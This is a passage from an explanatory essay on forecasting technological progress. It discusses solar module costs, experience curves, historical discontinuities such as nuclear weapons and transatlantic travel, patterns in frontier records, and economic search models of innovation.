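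Much of this result depends on two assumptions. The first is that building more modules causes costs to fall, which a good forecasting record doesn't establish. The second is that the costs of storage, grids and backup stay manageable as solar power grows. The early evidence on storage is favourable. Dardour and colleagues report that the installed cost of large batteries fell by about 30% in 2025, to about 95% below its 2010 level. But they also found that the average cost of electricity from new solar plants had not fallen for two years, despite cheaper equipment, because financing costs had risen and new plants produced slightly less electricity for their size.

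Modules now account for less than half the cost of a solar plant. In the countries IRENA examined, modules and inverters (which convert the current for the grid) together made up about 35% of it on average. Halving module prices would thus reduce the cost of the whole plant by less than 18%. A forecaster interested in electricity bills should therefore give the module trend less weight than it deserved in 2010, when modules were a larger part of the total. IRENA expects the cost of solar plants to keep falling until 2035, but more slowly than before.

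### What made modules cheaper

In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) divided the fall in module costs among its causes, much as Moore had done in 1975 for the growth of chips. They built a formula for a module's cost from quantities such as the price of silicon, the amount used in each cell, factory size and efficiency (the share of sunlight a module converts into electricity). They then calculated how much the change in each quantity contributed between 1980 and 2012, when the price fell by about 97%.

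Higher efficiency was the largest single cause of the decline in module costs, accounting for about a quarter of it. The rest came from cheaper and thinner silicon, larger wafers, cheaper non-silicon materials, fewer rejected products and bigger factories. Kavlak and colleagues found that, among the forces behind these changes, public and private research mattered most over the whole period, and economies of scale became almost as important after 2001.

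Higher efficiency lowers the cost per watt because a module of the same area produces more power. In full sunlight, a square metre receives about 1,000 watts, so a module that is 15% efficient produces about 150 watts per square metre. The main type of module in 2025 was about 24.4% efficient and would produce about 244 watts. If both modules cost the same per square metre to make, the more efficient one costs about 39% less per watt.

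Several inventions made this possible. In the 1980s Martin Green's group at the University of New South Wales developed the PERC cell, which has an insulating layer on the back so that the cell loses fewer electrons where silicon meets metal. In 2013 the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE presented TOPCon, which puts a very thin oxide layer under the metal contacts for the same purpose. Factories also switched to diamond-coated saw wires, which slice silicon into thinner wafers and waste less of it as dust.

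Specialists knew about some of these advances long before they affected prices, but the time each took to reach factories varied greatly. PERC took about 25 years to go from the laboratory to large-scale production, while TOPCon took about ten and had 88% of the market by 2025. Someone who read the research in 2013 could have listed both designs as candidates but couldn't have said when either would dominate. Farmer and Lafond were able to make their forecast without mentioning either design.

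Investors who bet on a particular successor to silicon wafers often lost money. During the silicon shortage, many expected that successor to be thin-film modules. The American company Solyndra, which made tubes coated with a material that contained no silicon, received a federal loan guarantee of $535 million in 2009. It went bankrupt in 2011, after conventional modules had become much cheaper. Modules did get cheaper, as expected, but mainly because of improvements in the silicon technology that Solyndra had hoped to replace.

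### Perovskite tandem cells

Silicon cells are approaching a physical limit. A single layer of silicon can convert at most about 29.4% of sunlight, because it wastes much of the energy in blue light and cannot absorb the longest infrared wavelengths. Even a module that reached this limit would cost only 17% less per watt than today's 24.4% module, if its cost per square metre stayed the same. Efficiency gains, the largest single source of past savings, can therefore reduce costs only a little further, just as Moore's memory chips in 1975 had little wasted space left to remove.

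The tandem cell is the main candidate to go further. It places a layer of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb blue light efficiently, on top of a silicon cell that collects the redder light passing through. Dardour and colleagues cite a record tandem efficiency of 34.85%. They report good results from small modules, but manufacturers are still testing large ones. They describe the industry as moving towards full commercial deployment within two years. Perovskites tend to break down in heat, moisture and strong light, so the main uncertainty is whether the modules will last for decades outdoors.

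The history of extreme-ultraviolet lithography is a reason for some caution about expectations that tandem modules will succeed commercially within a few years. Forecasters also need to define commercial success. The first sale has already happened, since Oxford PV shipped its first tandem modules to a customer in 2024, but tandems have not taken half the market.

A forecaster who is very unsure about tandem modules may still have a fairly good idea of the price of solar modules in 2030. If tandems reached 30% efficiency and cost the same per square metre as today's modules, the cost per watt would fall by 19%, which is about two years of progress at the historical rate. Most of that gain would disappear if the extra layer raised the cost per square metre by 15%. More efficient modules would also save on land, frames and labour, but those savings would soon be lost if the modules wore out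 in half the time.

Other inputs may matter as much. Silver is now expensive enough to affect the price of a module, and makers are trying to replace it with copper. The cheaper modules become, the more their price depends on the prices of raw materials, which do not follow Moore's law.

### Does production make modules cheaper?

The engineer Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 why Moore's and Wright's laws fit the same data. Suppose that cumulative production x grows at a steady rate r, and that cost p falls at a steady drift μ:

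x = x0·e^(rt) and p = p0·e^(μt)

Solving the first equation for time and putting the result into the second gives:

p = p0·(x/x0)^(μ/r)

This is Wright's law, but derived without assuming that production affects cost. With a drift of −0.10 and production growing at 0.31 a year, the exponent is −0.32, which gives a learning rate of 20%, about the figure commonly quoted for solar modules.

The two laws still have different implications for policy. If a government subsidises enough solar panels to double cumulative production earlier than planned, Wright's law implies that modules will become 20% cheaper as a result, while Moore's law implies that the subsidy will not affect the price.

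Lower costs can also increase production, an effect that Lafond and colleagues leave out of their model. In its own model, IRENA assumes that a 1% fall in the cost of solar plants raises worldwide deployment by about 1.34%. Suppose that research alone lowers costs, at a drift of −0.10, and that deployment grows only in response. Deployment will then grow at 0.134 a year, and a fitted experience curve will show a learning rate of about 40%, even though production experience did not lower costs.

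Solar data since 2013 allow a rough comparison of Wright's law and Moore's law, because growth in deployment slowed. Cumulative capacity rose 17.5-fold by the end of 2025, or 4.1 doublings. Starting from $0.82 per watt, a learning rate of 20% gives about $0.33, more than four times the Chinese export price in 2013 dollars. Wright's law was thus less accurate than Moore's, even with the actual deployment figures, and would have needed a learning rate of more than 40% to match the price. This is evidence against a fixed learning rate of 20%, but it does not rule out other effects of production. The largest Chinese factories opened during these years, and economies of scale need not follow cumulative output.

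A better test needs a case in which something other than falling costs drove production. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used American military manufacturing during the Second World War. The government ordered aircraft, ships and weapons because it needed them for the war, not because they had become cheaper. Output also rose and fell too abruptly to follow a smooth trend, which let the researchers separate the effect of experience from that of time. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and time.

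If the same split applied to solar modules, about −0.05 of a −0.10 drift would come from production and −0.05 from everything else. Costs would keep falling by about 5% a year even without new production experience, and doubling cumulative production would lower them by roughly 11% instead of 20%. Subsidies would still work, but each dollar would bring only about half the reduction predicted by a plain experience curve. The wartime figure may not transfer exactly, since factories in the 1940s were starting unfamiliar products under emergency conditions, whereas solar companies have made similar modules for decades and can learn from research done anywhere in the world.

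## How often progress jumps ahead of its trend

After October 2007, the cost of DNA sequencing fell far below its earlier trend. Transistors and solar modules had no break as abrupt, but three technologies are too few to show how common such jumps are. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps to learn whether AI was likely to progress smoothly or in a sudden leap.

### Measuring a jump in years

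AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) calls a jump far above the trend a discontinuity and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

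How often progress appears to jump ahead of its trend depends on the curve researchers draw through the earlier data. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* assumes a straight line or steady percentage growth unless the data clearly follow something else. It calls a discontinuity "large" if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and "robust" if, in a researcher's judgement, it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

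The estimated size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve is used for the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. If ships in general were on such a curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

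Measuring discontinuities in years also makes large ones much harder to achieve in fast-moving fields. A 100-year jump requires about a sevenfold improvement in a metric that grows 2% a year, but about a 400-trillion-fold improvement in one that grows 40% a year. Sequencing costs fell steeply, yet by 2011 they were only about 12 years ahead of their old trend. Jumps that pass the 100-year threshold are therefore mostly in metrics that had been improving slowly.

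### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found large, robust discontinuities in 12 of them, or 32%. Ten events produced them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC (height of structures)
- the Great Eastern (size of ships)
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858 and the second in 1866 (speed of short messages)
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919 (speed of crossing)
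- the Paris Gun of the First World War (altitude)
- the George Washington Bridge (length of span)
- nuclear weapons (explosive energy per weight)
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile in 1957 (speed of delivering a weapon)
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987 (working temperature)

On average, about 14% of the total progress in a trend came from such jumps. In the 12 trends that had at least one, the share was 38%.

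These figures are loose upper bounds on how common large jumps are in similar trends, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed discontinuous. They collected about ninety suggestions from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, and a bounty they offered, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. Farmer and Lafond's selection had the opposite bias, favouring products whose costs had fallen over the whole record.

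The average trend had about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, which would be a 1% chance per decade. This figure is a rough guide, and the true rate could be higher. The choice of trends makes it too high, but some of the records cover thousands of years with very little data, which makes it too low for modern times. Most of the discontinuities came after 1800.

Some kinds of metric jumped much more often than others. This table counts every discontinuity of at least ten years, including those that were not robust:

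| Kind of metric | Example | Trends | Share with a discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Size of a ship | 16 | 81% | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | Intensity of a light source | 8 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Performance of a product | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 33% | 0.3 |
| Other | Price of books | 8 | 13% | 0.6 |

A likely reason is that people often have little interest in pushing a single feature to its limit until a particular need arises. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile. Its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city, but the German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time without being worth building. Companies, by contrast,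 always have a reason to lower costs, so they are less likely to leave a large saving unused for decades. The evidence covers only a small number of trends, but it gives forecasters some reason to trust a trend in cost or overall performance more than one in size or speed.

### Nuclear explosives

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same work as one kilogram of that explosive. Over about a thousand years, chemists doubled it twice, from roughly 0.5 to 2. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, a further 11 doublings that would have taken around 5,600 years at the old pace. Using more detailed data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other reasonable choices of trend still give more than 3,000 years.

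Physics explains the size of the jump from chemical explosives to nuclear weapons. Grace (2015) points out in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that materials typically hold about a hundred thousand times as much nuclear energy as chemical energy per unit of weight. Even the weakest nuclear sources hold about a thousand times as much as the best chemical ones, so engineers could not cross the gap through small improvements. A physicist who knew how much energy fission releases could have predicted a huge jump that extending the trend in chemical explosives would have missed.

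On cost, there may have been no jump at all. AI Impacts estimates these costs for the explosive power of one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,400 |
| One more early nuclear bomb | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, with the cost of developing them | $111,000 |
| American plan for 3,000 weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The comparison is rough because the prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the rest of the bomb. Still, early nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional ones, although later nuclear weapons apparently were. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes a similar pattern in many fields, where the first version of a technology has little practical value but the technology then improves very quickly.

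A critic commenting on Korzekwa's post objected that people who cite yield per dollar have found the one metric on which the atomic bomb looks ordinary. In the critic's view, the world changed because physics allowed such a weapon at all. The objection is fair if the question is whether one aircraft could destroy a city, since matching a 20,000-ton explosion would have taken thousands of conventional bombers. But someone planning a military budget in 1946 would have cared about cost, and the older trend was a reasonable guide for that purpose.

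### Chess programs

Computer chess progressed far more smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating never jumped ten or more years ahead of its trend. The most noticeable departure was a four-year jump in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and a much stronger program, Rybka 3, to its tests at about the same time.

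How smooth progress looks depends partly on the scale. In chess, a player with an Elo rating 400 points higher than the opponent's is expected to score about 10 times as much, and a player rated 800 points higher about 100 times as much. A straight line in Elo over time is therefore exponential growth in this ratio.

In 1997, midway through this record, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and made news around the world. The Swedish ratings contain no large jump around that date. They can't show whether Deep Blue was ahead of the trend, because it ran on special hardware and was not on the list. But even steady progress eventually carries the best program past the best human, and that moment looks sudden to the public.

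### Jumps that forecasters could have seen coming

Some discontinuities happen because one technology overtakes another. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner crossing the Atlantic in 1909. If it could have flown across, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, but it could fly no more than a few hundred feet. Aircraft could not cover the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919. By then they were much faster, and the first non-stop crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped about 350 years ahead of its previous trend, although aircraft had been improving all along.

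The ballistic missile is an even clearer case. Its engine burns only at the start of the flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest earlier transatlantic aircraft in the record flew at 288 knots, so any missile that could make the crossing was bound to break the speed record by an enormous margin. Grace argues that someone following the progress of rockets could have forecast this. Forecasters should therefore track rivals to the current best technology, including those that do not yet qualify for the record, and ask what prevents them from qualifying.

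Forecasters also need to decide how fast to expect progress to be after a jump. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. In superconductors, for example, physicists had taken the leading theory to mean that no material could superconduct above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a related material passed 90 kelvin a year later. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and from then on it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

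Grace describes this link as a quick observation that needs checking, and it has exceptions. After a rapid series of ever taller pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Nobody built a larger ship than the Great Eastern, which lost money and never filled its holds, for about forty years. A jump is a good reason to doubt the old slope, but estimating a new one usually takes several more data points.

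### Sempere's estimate and the choice of metric

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid choosing technologies for their jumps. He took 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, read about each, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He rated the jumps in 12 of the 50 (24%) as big, including those in aviation, printing, radar and aluminium. He posted the full table in 2021 in the discussion of *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a debate about how suddenly AI might advance.

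Sempere guessed that about a third of his big jumps would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That would be 4 of the 50 technologies, which he rounded to 10%. For technologies that had such a jump, he put the yearly chance of one at about 1%, which makes it about 0.1% for a technology picked at random. This matches AI Impacts' average, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because Sempere's figure relies on a guess and the two projects define a jump differently.

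The 24% figure is probably too high for a forecaster who follows one metric. Sempere counted a technology if it had jumped in any important respect, and checking more metrics raises the chance of finding a jump. If each of ten independent metrics had a 5% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The figure may also be too high because Wikipedia's editors tend to write histories of technologies that turned out to matter.

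The MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, was one of the 12 big jumps, though Sempere marked it only as a "maybe". Others in the discussion replied that early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and that computing power per dollar kept improving at practically the same rate after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. A breakthrough can therefore be essential to a trend without causing a visible jump in it.

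Several other famous inventions look sudden on one metric and gradual on another:

- The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words. For short messages it was a discontinuity of about 2,000 years, but a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.
- Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker per day, yet American cotton production was already growing just as fast before it.
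- Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly. It was much less unpleasant than earlier treatments, but nobody has good figures for that.
- The printing press lowered the price of books sharply. Sempere counted it as a big jump, while AI Impacts did not class it as robust, partly because the earlier switch from parchment to paper had apparently caused a similar fall.

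Forecasters can therefore disagree about whether a technology will jump ahead of its trend even when they expect much the same future. They need to name the metric first, ideally one that somebody will use to make a decision.

Forecasters also need to state the period their estimates cover. The participants in the 2021 debate mentioned a 5% chance of a big discontinuity in AI, which Sempere thought was low compared with his own 24%. One reply was that the 5% referred to a jump around the time AI reached roughly human level, while the 24% covered a technology's whole history. Both figures could be right, since most jumps would happen at some other time.

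### Records in 6,700 tasks

Large jumps are rare, so even a long search finds only a few. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied a much more common event, the frontier record, which is a result that beats all earlier ones on the same task. They collected about 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks in nine datasets. These cover superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks, biomedical prediction contests, two sets of data science contests, programming contests, Formula 1 lap speeds, and laboratory experiments in which people took turns improving a wheel.

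About 85% of the solutions come from Kaggle, a website for data science contests. However, Yin and Wang analysed each dataset separately and found the same three patterns in all nine, so Kaggle alone does not account for them. There is less data on AI, with 10,439 results on 385 tasks, or about 27 per task.

Waits between records were usually short but occasionally extremely long. If every attempt had a one in ten chance of setting a record, only about one wait in 38,000 would last more than 100 attempts. Very long waits were far more common than this in the data, where the distribution of waits had a heavy tail. The probability of a wait of w attempts fell roughly in proportion to w^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 3. As a result, most attempts took place during a few long periods without progress.

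In every dataset, records also accumulated faster than logarithmically but more slowly than linearly. Blind luck would produce logarithmic growth. If every attempt were a random draw from the same pool, the nth attempt would have a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so 1,000 attempts would bring about 7 records and a million only about 14. Under linear growth, every attempt would have the same chance of setting a record, so a million attempts would bring 1,000 times as many records as 1,000 attempts. New records did get harder to set, but not nearly as quickly as they would under blind luck.

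Records tended to come in bursts separated by runs of long waits, which makes their total number hard to predict. If records came independently and a task was expected to have 100, the actual number would usually be between 80 and 120. But Yin and Wang found that the variance grew roughly with the square of the average, so the spread stayed large relative to the average even after many attempts. Some tasks built up far more records than others in the same field and kept their lead.

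Part of this last pattern may reflect differences between tasks. If some tasks are easy to improve and others have little room left for improvement, recent records will predict further records even if no single task changes. M'Hamdi and Jeong found no lasting effect of this kind in electronic components, although they counted only substantial advances and measured time in years. Either way, a long wait is no reason to expect a new record soon.

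### Radical resets and incremental refinements

Yin and Wang explain the patterns with a simple model. Each solution consists of a very large number of components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its overall performance is a weighted sum of these scores. Anyone making a new attempt does one of two things:

1. In a radical reset, they discard the existing solution and draw new random scores for all the components.
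2. In an incremental refinement, they copy the best solution so far and draw a new score for one component. The attempts continue with that component until someone improves it, and then move on to the next.

Suppose the current component has a score of 0.5. Each new draw has a 50% chance of beating it, so a record comes quickly. If the score is 0.99, the chance is only 1%, and the wait will probably be long. Nobody in the model knows in advance how hard a component will be to improve, but every failed attempt makes it more likely that the score is high, so long waits tend to continue. Once somebody improves the component, the search moves to a new one, which may be easy to improve, and a burst of records can follow.

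After n attempts in total, Q of them since the last record, the chance that the next w attempts bring no record is approximately:

n/(n + w) × Q/(Q + w)

The first factor comes from radical resets and the second from refinements. Take two tasks that have each had 1,000 attempts:

| Attempts since the last record | Chance of a record in the next 10 attempts | Chance of a record in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
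| 10 | 50% | 92% |
| 200 | 6% | 39% |

Knowing how recently someone set a record is very useful for predicting the next few attempts. It is much less useful for predicting how many records another million attempts will produce, because by then the search will have passed through many components of unknown difficulty. This is what Yin and Wang mean when they conclude that progress is predictable in the short run and unpredictable in the long run.

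The model has one adjustable number, the share of attempts that are radical, and its main predictions barely depend on its value. That makes the match with nine very different datasets more impressive, because Yin and Wang could not tune the model to each of them. But other models might produce the same patterns, and real engineers rarely choose between changing one part at random and changing everything.

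Yin and Wang could separately check the model's prediction that records should come faster when everyone can see and copy the best solution. The organisers of one series of programming contests at first published all solutions immediately, and later kept them secret for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed ones over the same length of time. In closed data science contests, the current record holder went on setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chances of setting one fell steadily. Yin and Wang expect similar differences between AI developers who publish their models and those who keep them private, but have not tested this.

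### Irregular records and smooth costs

Unpredictable records can coexist with the steady cost trends in Farmer and Lafond's data because Yin and Wang counted records without regard to their size. Ten records that each improve a result by 1% improve it by about 10% in total, while ten that each double it multiply it by 1,024, yet both count as ten. If most records are small, performance on a task can improve fairly smoothly even when the number of records is erratic.

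Yin and Wang also measured time in attempts, not years. If the number of attempts per year doubles, a wait of 100 attempts takes half as long. Chip makers kept density growing steadily this way, by adding researchers as each doubling required more work. To turn their results into dates, forecasters must therefore predict how many attempts people will make, just as they must predict production when using Wright's law.

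A forecaster could reasonably use an AI benchmark's recent history to estimate whether one of the next few submissions will set a record. That history is little help in predicting the score in five years, because the forecaster can't tell from it how large the records will be or how many people will still be trying. Forecasting the score requires a trend in the score over time, with an error range based on how much its yearly gains have varied.

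## Why unpredictable inventions can add up to a steady trend

A trend can be steady because many small gains average out, because people search for improvements in a way that brings regular returns, or because new techniques replace old ones in time. It can also seem steady because people remember only the trends that lasted. More than one explanation can apply to the same technology, but they imply different things about when its trend will end.

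### Averaging many small gains

Suppose a company runs 100 small projects a year. Each has a 50% chance of success, and each success lowers the cost of its product by about 0.2%. A rival runs only two projects a year, also with a 50% chance each, but each success lowers its product's cost by about 10%. Both companies can expect their costs to fall by about 10% a year.

| | 100 small projects | Two large projects |
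|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the yearly fall | 1 percentage point | 7 percentage points |
| Chance of no progress in a year | practically zero | 25% |
| Error factor for the cost after ten years | 1.03 | 1.25 |

The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of projects, but the gain's standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, because good and bad luck partly cancel. Luck also partly cancels over time, so even the rival's progress would look fairly steady on a chart covering several decades.

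This works only if there are many projects, their results are nearly independent, and none of them dominates. A little dependence does a lot of damage. If the results of n projects have a correlation of ρ with one another, the total varies as much as it would with this many independent projects:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 100 projects have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, their average result varies as much as that of about nine independent projects. Adding more projects can never raise that number above ten. One dominant project also makes progress less steady. If a single project with a 50% chance of success supplied half of the expected 10% fall in cost, the cost would fall by roughly 5% in some years and 15% in others, however many small projects the company ran alongside it.

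Real costs fall much less smoothly than those of the company with 100 projects, where the standard deviation of progress is a tenth of the average. In Farmer and Lafond's estimates, the volatility is about half the size of the drift for transistors, about equal to it for DNA sequencing, and one and a half times as large for solar modules. Four projects a year, each with a 50% chance, would produce about as much variation as transistors had. The chip industry had far more than four projects, so things that affect many projects at once, as the silicon shortage did for solar modules, must cause much of the variation. Averaging is therefore a better explanation of why these trends look steady over decades than of how they change from year to year.

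The same arithmetic shows the limits of Kurzweil's comparison with a gas. In a gas of a trillion trillion independent molecules, random variation changes the total by around one part in a trillion. With 100 independent projects, it changes the total by around one part in ten. Projects are also less independent than gas molecules, because they can copy one another's successes and lose funding in the same recession. Conservation of energy also keeps the average energy of the molecules constant in a sealed, insulated container. No comparable law fixes how fast a technology improves, so even if averaging explains why a trend is smooth, it can't explain why its slope stays the same.

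Floyd (2007), in *Thermodynamics, entropy and disorder in futures studies*, finds Kurzweil's analogy attractively simple but warns against extending the laws of thermodynamics to things that are not thermodynamic systems, where the evidence for those laws may not apply. Most of Floyd's criticism concerns writers who misuse entropy, but Kurzweil's argument relies only on the averaging of independent events. The clustering of records in Yin and Wang's data is a more direct problem, because it amplifies fluctuations in the number of records instead of averaging them away. Kurzweil's conclusion may still be right for a particular cost, but the analogy with a gas gives no reason to believe it.

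### Searching for better methods

Averaging takes the size of each gain as given. The economist John Muth tried to explain where the gains come from in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986). In his model, firms try methods at random from a fixed set of possibilities and keep the best one found so far.

Suppose that a random method is equally likely to cost anything between nothing and $1. The best of t methods then costs, on average:

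cost = 1 / (1 + t)

On average, the best method costs 10 cents after nine attempts, 5 cents after 19 and 1 cent after 99. When the best method costs 10 cents, only one attempt in ten beats it, but a success halves the cost on average. Improvements get rarer as the cost falls, but each one still cuts it by about the same percentage. The result is Wright's law, with attempts in place of production and a learning rate that approaches 50%.

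Muth's theory also explains some irregularities in real cost records. Early progress is slower than the later curve would suggest, gains come at uneven intervals, and they eventually stop. But a learning rate of 50% is much too high for most products.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, trace the slower progress to the way a product's parts depend on one another. Take a lamp made of a battery that costs 40 cents, a case that costs 30 and a bulb that costs 50. An attempt to improve it goes like this:

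1. The manufacturer picks a part at random, say the battery.
2. A different battery needs a different case, so the costs of both parts will change.
3. The manufacturer tries a new pair at random. The battery costs 20 cents and the case costs 60.
4. The new pair costs 80 cents and the old one cost 70, so the manufacturer rejects it, even though the battery alone was cheaper.
5. A later attempt produces a 35-cent battery and a 15-cent case. The manufacturer accepts this pair, and the lamp now costs $1.00 instead of $1.20.

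If the cost of each part is equally likely to be anything up to $1, the chance that a random pair costs less than 70 cents is 0.7²/2, or about 25%. Once the pair costs 7 cents, the chance that a new random pair costs less is 0.07²/2, or about one in 400. A tenfold fall in cost therefore makes the next success a hundred times less likely. The same fall would make success only ten times less likely for a part that the manufacturer could change without changing any others, and a thousand times less likely for three linked parts.

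In general, cost falls in proportion to

attempts^(−1/(γd))

Here d is the number of parts that must change together, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of one part. With γ = 1, the learning rate per doubling of attempts is:

| Parts that change together | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 16% |

The total number of parts does not affect this long-run rate, although a product with more parts takes longer to reach it. Engineers can therefore help a product improve quickly by designing parts that can be replaced without disturbing the rest.

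The model can produce both smooth and jerky progress. McNerney and colleagues simulated products with seven parts, running each design 50,000 times. In one design, four parts were equally hard to improve, and the total cost fell steadily because random differences in their progress averaged out. In another, one part was much harder to improve. It came to account for most of the cost, which then stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever that part improved.

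Solar modules' usual learning rate of about 20% fits the model if γd is about 3. But any learning rate fits some value of γd, so this is a weak test. McNerney and colleagues propose a better test, mapping how the parts of many products depend on one another and checking whether designs with more interdependent parts improved more slowly. They didn't carry it out, and they point out that γ is hard to measure. A fixed γd is also hard to reconcile with recent solar prices. Matching the fall in module prices since 2013 requires a γd of only about 1.2, so either improvements became easier to find or attempts grew much faster than production. The model fits DNA sequencing worst during the steepest fall in its cost, when laboratories replaced the whole design, which the model assumes never changes.

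Random trial and error is also a poor description of what engineers do. Cunningham (2025) distinguishes between searches in which each result gives no information about the others, searches in which a result is informative only about similar designs, and searches in which an underlying structure lets people predict results far from anything they have tried. Chip makers were often doing the third kind. Dennard's rules let them predict how a transistor half the size would behave before anyone could make one, so they knew to make transistors smaller and had to work out how. That probably explains why transistors improved so regularly better than any model of random search does.

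### More research and more combinations

In these search models, progress slows if the number of attempts per year stays constant, because each doubling of the total takes twice as long as the one before. For the cost to fall by the same percentage every year, the number of attempts per year has to grow exponentially, unless something else makes the search easier.

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, set out to explain why American research employment had increased sixfold in four decades while productivity growth and the number of patents stayed roughly constant. In the model from his earlier working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), researchers draw new techniques at random from a pool that never improves. As the best known technique gets better, it takes more draws to beat it, so a growing research effort produces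 only a constant flow of patents. Companies keep paying for the extra research because a better technique is worth more in a larger economy.

For productivity to grow exponentially, each improvement must be a constant percentage on average, however good the current technique already is. Kortum shows that this requires a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a draw is better than x is x^(−β). If β is 3, for example, a draw that beats the record has a one in eight chance of being at least twice as good, whatever the record is. Productivity then grows at this rate:

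growth in productivity = growth in cumulative draws / β

With draws growing by 6% a year and a β of 3, productivity grows by 2% a year.

Kortum's model explains steady growth in a whole economy but not in a single product. If each new idea is a random draw from an unchanging pool, the expected number of records, or draws better than all earlier ones, grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws. If cumulative draws grow at 6.5% a year, about the rate at which chip research grew, a product can expect 0.065 records a year, or one every 15 years on average. New generations of chips appeared every two or three years. Growth is smooth in Kortum's model because he assumes an unlimited number of products, whose lucky and unlucky years cancel out. To apply the model to chips, a forecaster would have to treat each chip as a collection of many parts that researchers improve separately.

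*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows how steady growth can arise without a Pareto distribution. It treats ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients. If each ingredient is either in or out, N ingredients make 2^N recipes, so 10 ingredients make about a thousand and 20 make about a million. Most of these recipes are useless. Jones recounts that the economist George Akerlof asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream" when Paul Romer presented such calculations at a seminar.

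Jones assumes that very good recipes are much rarer than in Kortum's model. Recipe quality follows a thin-tailed distribution, as people's heights do. For one such distribution, the exponential, the best of K draws grows only with the logarithm of K. But if N ingredients can be combined into 2^N recipes, the logarithm of the number of recipes is proportional to N. When the number of ingredients grows by 3% a year, so does the quality of the best recipe.

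Progress in this model also gets smoother. Going from 100 ingredients to 103 multiplies the number of recipes by eight, which produces about two records, each an improvement of about 1.4%. Going from 1,000 to 1,030 produces about 21 records of 0.14% each. The growth rate is the same, but it comes from ten times as many improvements. In Kortum's model, by contrast, improvements stay as large and as rare as they were at the start.

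Jones predicts a rising flow of valuable ideas and cites growth in patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications as support. Kortum predicts a constant flow and cites domestic patents, which showed little trend in the United States from the 1920s to around 1990. Which prediction the patent data support therefore depends largely on which patents and decades researchers count. Jones's model also requires people to learn the value of an enormous number of recipes. A hundred ingredients can be combined into about 10^30 recipes, so researchers would have to rule out nearly all of them without trying them, and the model doesn't explain how.

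### One technique after another

These models also assume that researchers always draw from the same pool of possibilities, while real researchers sometimes find a new one. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises Muth's model and its successors for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. Evenson and Kislev had already included a version of this exchange in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976). In their model, applied researchers search a given set of possibilities, and basic research shifts that set. If both kinds of research continue at a constant level, the pace at which basic knowledge advances determines the long-run rate of progress.

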